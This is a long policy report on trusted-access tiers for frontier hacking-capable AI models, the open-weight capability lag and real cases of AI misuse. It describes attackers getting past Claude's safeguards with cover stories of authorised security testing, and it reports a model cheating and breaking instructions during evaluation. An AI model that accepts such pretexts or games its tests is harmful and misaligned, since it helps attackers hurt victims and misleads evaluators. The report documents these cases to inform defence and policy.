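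This closely resembled the scheme in the executive order and came a month before the framework was due. OpenAI has a commercial reason to describe its cooperation as willing, and no evidence shows what would have happened if it had refused. But when it decided, a government letter had made two of its main competitor's models unavailable. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* had predicted that participation might become nearly mandatory, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

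By mid-July journalists were describing a government list of approved users. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, membership of the "trusted partner" programme was one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, and outsiders were confused about how it worked.

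The administration's formal position is that it does not approve releases. The order disclaims mandatory licensing, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has presented the policy as a way to secure AI without writing new rules, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*. This position is hard to sustain for Mythos 5 in late June, when Anthropic needed a licence to serve any foreign national and only the organisations on the government's annex were exempt. The public evidence against it is weaker for GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave officials the names of its partners, but this does not prove that officials chose them, and the public had the model within two weeks.

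An official who asks for a delay can influence a release without having any power to approve it. The more a developer fears what will happen if it refuses, the less it matters that the official lacks that power. CyberScoop observed that the White House keeps changing its position on whether to limit commercial releases. The administration had discarded its predecessor's rules in 2025 and argued against restricting the industry.

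### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been completed on time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with a few large companies. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those entitled to see it. Three people told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

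The framework's contents are known only through people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit ones that are nearly ready for release.

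During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, interprets this as a limit on the developer's own staff. If she is right, this is notable because customer tiers do not restrict a company's own engineers. The limit would last at most 30 days, though, and engineers could still use the model for months before the company submitted it.

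The framework excludes open-weight models, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. But a review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded.

There are practical reasons for the exemption. The open models that most worry Washington come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. If only American developers had their open models reviewed, they would be slowed down and their Chinese competitors would not. But the exemption also means that the order's trusted partners get a head start only over people who are waiting for the closed model, and not over anyone who downloads an equally capable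 open one.

### Arguments over secrecy

Some of the secrecy is justified. The order requires the government to classify its hacking tests, which would lose much of their value if published. Developers could train a model to do well on them or to score just below the threshold. Publishing them might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers most serious, or expose unpatched flaws. If the list of partners were public, foreign spies would know whose accounts to steal.

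These reasons do not apply to the whole framework. The order does not require the framework to be either secret or public. The government could publish how an organisation applies to be a partner, what security it needs, who decides and how to appeal, without disclosing any test questions. Mayer Brown suggested that once BIS had identified the technical features that concern it, the agency could publish a control that set out the threshold for every developer. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and said it could not work if only technology companies had read it.

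Critics from both political sides wanted the framework published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan objected that the national security agencies controlled it, and she co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian agency in charge. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the text.

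Stan's title states the complaint of smaller developers. The large companies know what the government expects and can plan their models and launches around it, while their competitors have to guess. Many companies with less advanced models will probably fall outside the framework, which spares them the review but also keeps them out of discussions with the government. Some open-weight developers told Nolan that they did not know whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

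It is too early to say which effect is larger. Avoiding the review saves a company up to 30 days per model, an advantage when competitors release new models every few months. The value of apparent approval depends on whether buyers such as banks and hospitals start to ask for it.

Favouritism could also affect which partners get access. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the government's role could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. A bank or security firm that wants early access to the best hacking model has a reason to avoid offending officials, even if they never punish anyone. Published criteria would make an unfair refusal easier to show, but would not remove that pressure.

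### Allied governments and firms

The June shutdown affected the whole world at once. Axios reported that losing the two models had stunted US allies' security capabilities. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its staff still counted as foreign persons under the directive's wording. The directive treated a British official, a Japanese bank and a Russian intelligence officer the same way. Foreign organisations in Project Glasswing presumably kept Claude Mythos Preview, because the directive did not cover Anthropic's older models.

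Allies also waited longer to regain access. The listed American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, five days before anyone abroad. The delay was short, but it showed that the government was willing to treat defenders differently by nationality even when they did the same work.

The August framework did not settle the position of US allies. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. There is little public information about what individual allies lost or were later promised. Some governments may have private arrangements, as AISI does for testing.

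A foreign company that depends on one American model can lose it within hours because of a letter the company has never seen. Greenberg Traurig advised firms to record which of their systems could call Fable or Mythos and to prepare a substitute. Finding a substitute is easy for writing or customer service, where several models are good enough, but harder for a security team that chose Mythos 5 because weaker models could not do the work.

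### The position in December 2026

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and there is no sign that it has done so since. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. Under the order, a developer and the government choose them together. In practice, an organisation that wants early access applies to the developer, which may consult officials, as Anthropic does for its highest security tier. The applicant has little way of knowing how much the officials' views will affect the decision.

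The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six companies signed in September, has not changed this. Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company promised to set up a safety-monitoring team and appoint an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

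These milestones are about whether models behave as intended, for example whether they get into computer systems unexpectedly, and not about who may use them. The Accord could still affect access slightly. An auditor may need a version with fewer safeguards to do the job properly, and each company would then have to trust the staff and accounts of one more outside organisation.

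## How restricted capabilities reach people outside the tiers

People left off a list of trusted users can make do with another model that is about as good. In 2026 they could buy a later public model, use somebody else's account or download an open-weight model that had nearly caught up. Rival developers could also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, and thieves could steal the weights. These routes differ in how much of the capability they provide and whether the developer can undo the loss.

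### Later public models

Developers often release public models that outperform an earlier restricted one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Ordinary customers get only part of the model's hacking ability, because the model completes almost no advanced hacking requests with its standard safeguards on. They still get better programming help, which is useful for the parts of an attack that look like normal work. Some users also bypass a hosted model's safeguards, and they gain more each time the model improves.

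This route is the easiest to reverse because the developer can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, but it cannot take back an exploit that a customer has already written.

### Stolen and resold accounts

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it later called Storm-2139. The group had collected Microsoft customers' API keys, used them to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, and sold the access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities. Buyers didn't have to show identification or sign a contract, and they could do whatever the key's owner was allowed to do. A key from an organisation using models with relaxed safeguards would therefore be worth much more than an ordinary one.

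A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes of learning about the theft, but detecting it may take longer. For example, outsiders reportedly used Mythos Preview for two weeks through a contractor's access.

Resellers also serve customers in countries where a developer does not sell. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its traffic with ordinary requests. Banning one account does little to stop a seller that has thousands more. Anthropic also said that some of the customers behind such traffic were Chinese AI developers collecting training data.

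### Distillation

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 3.4 million of the requests to Moonshot. For comparison, a Stanford group used 52,000 examples to build Alpaca in 2023. The evidence is Anthropic's own account data, which outsiders cannot check.

More accusations followed as Chinese models improved. Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve its new model, Kimi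 K3.

The dates make the Kimi K3 accusation harder to assess. Fable 5 came out in June but was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left Moonshot little time to collect a large set of Fable 5's answers and train on them, though it might have been enough for a late stage of training.

Distillation can only copy what the original model will output. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training examples taken from Claude would contain few good answers to them. This is the outlet's inference, and a model would show the same pattern if its developer had never used Claude but had neglected hacking. If the inference is right, filters on a public model protect against copying as well as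 direct misuse.

Access restrictions do not stop a rival from training its own model in the same skill. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The original developer can close the accounts that supplied data for a copy, but it cannot remove anything from an existing copy or an independently trained rival.

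### Theft of weights

The best-documented losses of model weights are leaks by people who had legitimate copies, such as the LLaMA leak of 2023, rather than break-ins. In January 2024, an employee of a customer with early access leaked a compressed version of a model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and described the model as old. Neither model was among the strongest of its day. If a foreign intelligence service stole a stronger one, the developer might not find out or might not disclose the theft.

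Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as freely as an open-weight one. The developer cannot recall the copy, so all the protection has to come before the theft. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the files are large, the limit should force a thief to copy them slowly and make the theft more likely to be noticed. The limit offers less protection against an executive like Peter Williams of Trenchant, who could authorise exceptions or oversee the inquiry into the theft.

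Stolen weights also lose their advantage over time, because the thief's copy stays the same while free models improve. Half a year with a model as good as Mythos might be very valuable to a spy service, but a criminal could usually wait for free models to catch up.

### How far behind the open models are

The capability lag is how long a criminal would have to wait for an open-weight model to match the leading closed one, and several groups have tried to measure it. Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

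The measured lag between open and closed models depends on how "caught up" is defined. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. But both scores are estimates, and their wide margins of error overlap. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates. Under that rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 was four months. It would be six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher. Epoch had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

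In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* directly measured the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert difficulty and included finding a flaw and taking apart a compiled program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are both four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

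On The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new. AISI summed this up as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

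Other estimates fall in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applied Epoch's approach to hacking tests in October. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. A study described in an issue of the newsletter Import AI, reposted by 4o4-ai, compared models by how long their hacking tasks take a human expert.

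| Source | Open model | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 months |
| 4o4-ai, 2026 | GLM-5 | Length of hacking task | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
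| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

Open models are further behind on hacking than on general ability, and furthest behind on long attacks. This may be partly because their developers concentrate on the well-known public tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so its estimate of how far they lag in general ability may be too low.

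AISI and Epoch also measure the lag on different days. AISI measures it on the day an open model is released, when the gap is smallest. Epoch averages over every day, including the weeks after a release, when closed models move further ahead. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the day it came out and no better open model appeared for six weeks, the lag by then was five and a half months.

How to count restricted models is the least certain part of measuring the lag. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and closed developers do not always release their best models. The lag is also measured from past releases. The models that GLM-5.2 matched in July all came out before Mythos Preview, whose abilities were one of the largest jumps AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figure for the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump as quickly.

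### Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview

Eight months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, the question can be checked by comparing it with Kimi K3 on some of the same tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3's results from joint testing in July. The figures for Mythos Preview are from the spring.

| Test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
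|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: average step reached, of 32 | 22 (April version) | 11 | 17 |
| The Last Ones: complete attacks in 10 attempts | 3 (April version), 6 (May version) | None reported | 1 |
| ExploitBench: flaws that gave full control, of 41 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

Kimi K3 had not caught up. It could sometimes complete a whole network attack, which only closed models had done before, but it could not finish a single exploit of the most serious kind. The comparison is slightly uneven, since Anthropic ran its own model on ExploitBench. UK AISI and CAISI also called their results preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting of Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. A difference of 21 to 0 is too large for either problem to explain. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports the same weakness in private tests. The model was much more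 reliable than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no verified success on the hardest set.

Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security firm Semgrep, held the same view in July. His company had found GLM-5.2 better than Claude at detecting one common type of flaw. But he told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspicion into a working exploit, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that."

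Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held the weights back for two weeks. Z.ai reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that only those two models beat GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. Safeguards may have lowered the two American models' scores if Z.ai tested them through their public interfaces. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and ranked it as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

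Anthropic went further in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, where Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help and had no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when free models look dangerous, but the finding also weakens the case for Anthropic's own restrictions.

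The most concrete independent evidence concerns Firefox. Mozilla publishes the source code of a repair some time before users receive the update, so an attacker can use the repair to exploit the flaw in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Epoch researchers gave GLM-5.3 such repairs and that it wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, each needing one click from the victim. Mythos Preview's Firefox test was related because it also began with known flaws, but it started from crashes, which point to a flaw less directly than a repair does.

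Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. On Barry's index it matches closed models from 6 to 7 months before August, which means January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular saw the model complete some multistage attacks but also break its instructions during testing, and cheating can inflate a model's score.

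GLM-5.3 can probably build an exploit for a known flaw as well as Mythos Preview can. It is much less certain that it matches Mythos Preview at finding new flaws or completing long attacks. A firm answer would require ten attempts at The Last Ones under AISI's April limit of 100 million tokens, and an independent run of ExploitBench with the tools Mythos Preview had.

Closed models had improved again by December. AISI built a better-defended simulated network, Zero Energy, with automatic protection on its machines and no deliberately planted way in. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's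 National Cyber Security Centre estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months, and he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

### What the capability costs

Pilz, Heim and Brown predicted in 2023 that any fixed level of performance would get cheaper, and AISI's July figures fit that prediction for hacking. An attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less within five months. These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, so part of each difference may be profit margin.

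Attacks with closed models are getting cheaper too. Breaking into Zero Energy typically cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits cost roughly $1,000 each, which a small criminal group could easily afford.

Running the model privately is more expensive. GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), although *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for the model that Z.ai published. At one byte per parameter, the model needs 700 gigabytes of memory by the first count or 320 by the second, while a good graphics card for home use has about 32. The user therefore needs a server with several data-centre chips, which is expensive to buy but can be rented by the hour. The alternative is to pay a hosting company for each request. A rented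 server leaves a payment record, and a hosting company may monitor or bar its customers, so an attacker who avoids the developer's checks can still face checks by other companies.

The hardware needed for a given level of capability also shrinks over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. Epoch compared general performance, and hacking ability may take longer to reach home hardware.

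Attackers still need skill to use these models. Dennison said the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came not from the model but from the software around it, which chooses the code to examine and directs the model to likely weak points. An attacker has to write or obtain that software, set up a copy of the target, and tell real exploits from false reports. A professional gang can do this, but a hacktivist who floods websites with traffic probably cannot until someone packages these steps into a ready-made tool.

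### Arguments over restricting open weights

Supporters of restriction stress that nobody can recall a published model. AISI says that publishing models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI says the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

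Supporters of open weights answer that defenders need models that will not refuse their requests. Their best example is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Safeguards on American models blocked the company's requests for help with its investigation, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can protect against millions more. A hospital or bank can also run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can keep using the model even if the developer's terms or US export policy change, a protection that foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June did not have.

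The example supports releasing capable open models, but not necessarily the strongest models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the task, even though it was weaker than the best closed models. Trusted access could meet part of the same need if defenders got approval before an attack.

As a compromise, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model. It admitted that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were published. Developers can delay every release this way without giving up openness. But two weeks is a short time for repairing flaws, since maintainers had repaired few of those reported under Project Glasswing after about two months.

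A legal restriction would have the same problem as a US review of open models, because the strongest ones come from China. The US government could forbid American companies to host or use them, but criminals would ignore the ban and firms like Hugging Face would lose a tool. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A restriction would work much better if the Chinese government also wanted one, and it has its own reasons to worry about what criminals could do to Chinese networks.

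### What tiers can achieve while open models are free

If open weights stay unrestricted, tiers on closed models can delay the spread of a capability by roughly the lag between closed and open models. By the 2026 estimates, that lag is about four to seven months for most hacking skills and perhaps longer for sustained attacks on well-defended networks. OpenAI and Anthropic can't extend the delay by changing their tiers, because it depends on what other developers publish.

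The delay starts again with each stronger model, so approved defenders can keep using something better than what is freely available. Once an open model can do a task as well as a hosted one, withholding the hosted model for that task mainly hinders defenders, so developers have a good case for relaxing its safeguards there. They still have some reason to keep refusing the general public, because an unskilled person can open a chat window much more easily than set up a 700-gigabyte model.

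## Which spies, criminals and hacktivists have used AI models

Spies, criminals and hacktivists have all used AI models in real attacks, and in nearly every public case anyone could buy or download the model they used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, the people behind them used ordinary Claude models, not Fable or Mythos. There is no well-documented case of a spy or criminal attacking anyone with a version from a trusted access programme.

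### From research help to extortion

In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft gave an early account of state hackers using language models. They closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to look up technical information, translate documents and fix code. OpenAI thought the models had added little to what the groups could already do.

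In October 2024, a Tokyo court gave Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old with no career in computing, a suspended prison sentence for making ransomware with the help of free chatbots. Police had found no sign that the program had harmed anyone.

By the summer of 2025 a criminal was using a model to carry out attacks as well as prepare them. Anthropic tracks this person as GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group". The criminal used Claude Code, a public product that can write programs and run commands on a computer. According to The Japan Times (2025), the attacker hit at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

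The criminal set the goals and gave Claude standing instructions, with a cover story about authorised security testing. Claude looked for ways into the victims' networks, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It then studied the victims' finances, suggested how much each could pay and drafted the ransom notes. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The criminal threatened to publish the files but did not encrypt any. Anthropic found the activity on its own service, closed the accounts and built a detector for similar behaviour. The number of victims who paid is not public.

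The evidence for ransomware run by AI is weaker. PromptLock, which the security firm ESET announced in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware, turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. It used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its own attack code. That month Anthropic also reported banning a seller, apparently based in Britain, who had used Claude to develop ransomware and offered it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. He ran the business himself but seems to have been unable to write the hardest parts of the code without Claude.

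### The espionage case of November 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Two months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of Anthropic's account, the group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation on its own. The group broke into a small number of the targets.

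The operators again used a public version of Claude Code. They told it that it was running defensive tests for a security firm. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude explored the networks, broke into some systems, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as stolen secrets, so the operators had to check its results.

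AI CERTs, a certification company, noted that outsiders had validated little of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file details that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get so much work out of models that often refused everyone else's requests or failed at them. Anthropic also mistakenly wrote at first that the model had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

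The 80 to 90% figure is the share of the work the model did. People did the rest, which included choosing the victims and deciding whether to go further, so an operation can use a model for most of its work and still depend on a few skilled people.

The basic account became more believable in 2026, when Google and the FBI, neither of which relies on Anthropic's logs, described other attackers who left much of an intrusion to AI agents. The claim that the Chinese state sponsored GTG-1002 has no such support, and most of the evidence for it remains private.

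### Criminals and zero-days in 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported malicious programs that query an AI model during an attack. A later edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had built with AI.

The exploit worked against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web page. It let someone who already had a valid password get past the second login check. The group planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google and the tool's maker dealt with the flaw before the campaign began, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026).

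Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had a textbook layout, tutorial-style explanations and a made-up severity score. The score is the best of these clues, since a human author would have had little reason to invent one. But the clues are better evidence that AI wrote the exploit than that AI found the flaw, and they do not identify the model. Google says only that it does not believe the group used its own model, Gemini.

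John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said criminals tend to use a zero-day quickly and on many targets because extortionists have to tell their victims that they have been robbed, which makes it hard to keep using the same flaw. Spies can stay quiet for years. Cheaper zero-days would therefore probably show up first as sudden waves of criminal attacks, even if spies were getting them too.

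By November Google had found an operation that could run without a human operator. Its owner had left a server exposed to the internet. The server held a program called exploit_agent, which was connected to several leading models and to others that ran locally. When the maker of a popular web application issued a patch, the program identified the flaw that the patch fixed, wrote an exploit and launched it. Brumley and his colleagues had automated part of this work in 2008. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that comments on the server were in Russian and that the owner seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear whether the owner was a criminal, a spy or something else.

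Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may explain much of the rise, but one month is a small sample, and defenders were also using AI to look for attacks and flaws, which could have raised the count. A count of published exploits would be even weaker evidence. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and security staff had to test each one.

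The criminals in Anthropic's September report were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They mostly did not use zero-days. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The operation collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. The criminals also broke into another software supplier and took data from thousands of its customers. Other affiliates stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

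These affiliates used public Claude models. For about three weeks, they ran attacks with an API key stolen from a victim, who was billed for the usage. Google's investigators found similar thefts elsewhere. In the worst incidents, thieves ran up $1 million in charges on victims' accounts before anyone stopped them. The thieves resell such access through underground shops for between 10 cents and $25 per million tokens.

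Speed is the clearest change in the criminal cases. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro described another case in which a criminal used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours.

### One free tool, several kinds of attacker

ARTEX, a program that directs AI agents through an intrusion, is the best test of how quickly different attackers take up the same tool. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised security testing. It has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi, and types a goal in plain language.

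Attackers were using it by August at the latest, the FBI said in an alert on 13 November. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) lists four of them:

- Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in October after an intrusion at ConnectWise Cloud Backup. The security firm Huntress counted at least 162 compromised customer environments.
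- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group according to the security firm CrowdStrike, aimed at more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine.
- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- A South Korean gang attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX, and stole about 8.2 million records. Police arrested seven suspects.

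Spies and thieves were both using ARTEX within about four months of its release. Nobody had to steal or resell it, because its developer had already made it available to everyone. With the iPhone kit Coruna, ten months passed between the first use Google saw and the first use by criminals.

ARTEX's developer took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but by then other GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), and someone was selling a commercial edition. In early November, researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, though some may belong to legitimate testers.

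The models the FBI found most often on attacker-controlled machines were Chinese, above all DeepSeek's Flash models. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) quotes the bureau's explanation that the models are capable and cheap, and show no obvious safeguards when the user describes the work as security testing. DeepSeek publishes weights but also sells hosted access, and the FBI's summary does not distinguish between the two. Either way, these attackers did not need a restricted American model and preferred a cheap one that was good enough, even though the best open models were still months behind.

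### Spies with ordinary accounts

The most capable state user in Anthropic's report is GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking operator whose methods match those of Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

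Claude helped with every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator had agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. If any did, the agents rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Defenders have long relied on detection to force attackers into weeks of extra work, but here it caused very little. The operator also used DarkSword, the iPhone kit that had leaked in the spring. A state service with its own developers was therefore using a public AI model and a kit that common thieves also had.

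Another group, GTG-10007, is harder to classify. Its members spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, and at least two were undergraduates. They had Claude look for flaws in security products day and night, and confirmed several of the resulting zero-days in their own laboratory. One part of this work produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage, and the group did scan foreign governments and collect American military documents. But Anthropic also says the group concentrated its hands-on intrusions on victims inside China, which would be odd for a Chinese intelligence unit. The members may have been contractors, or students hoping to become contractors, since one was being interviewed for a hacking job at a Chinese security company.

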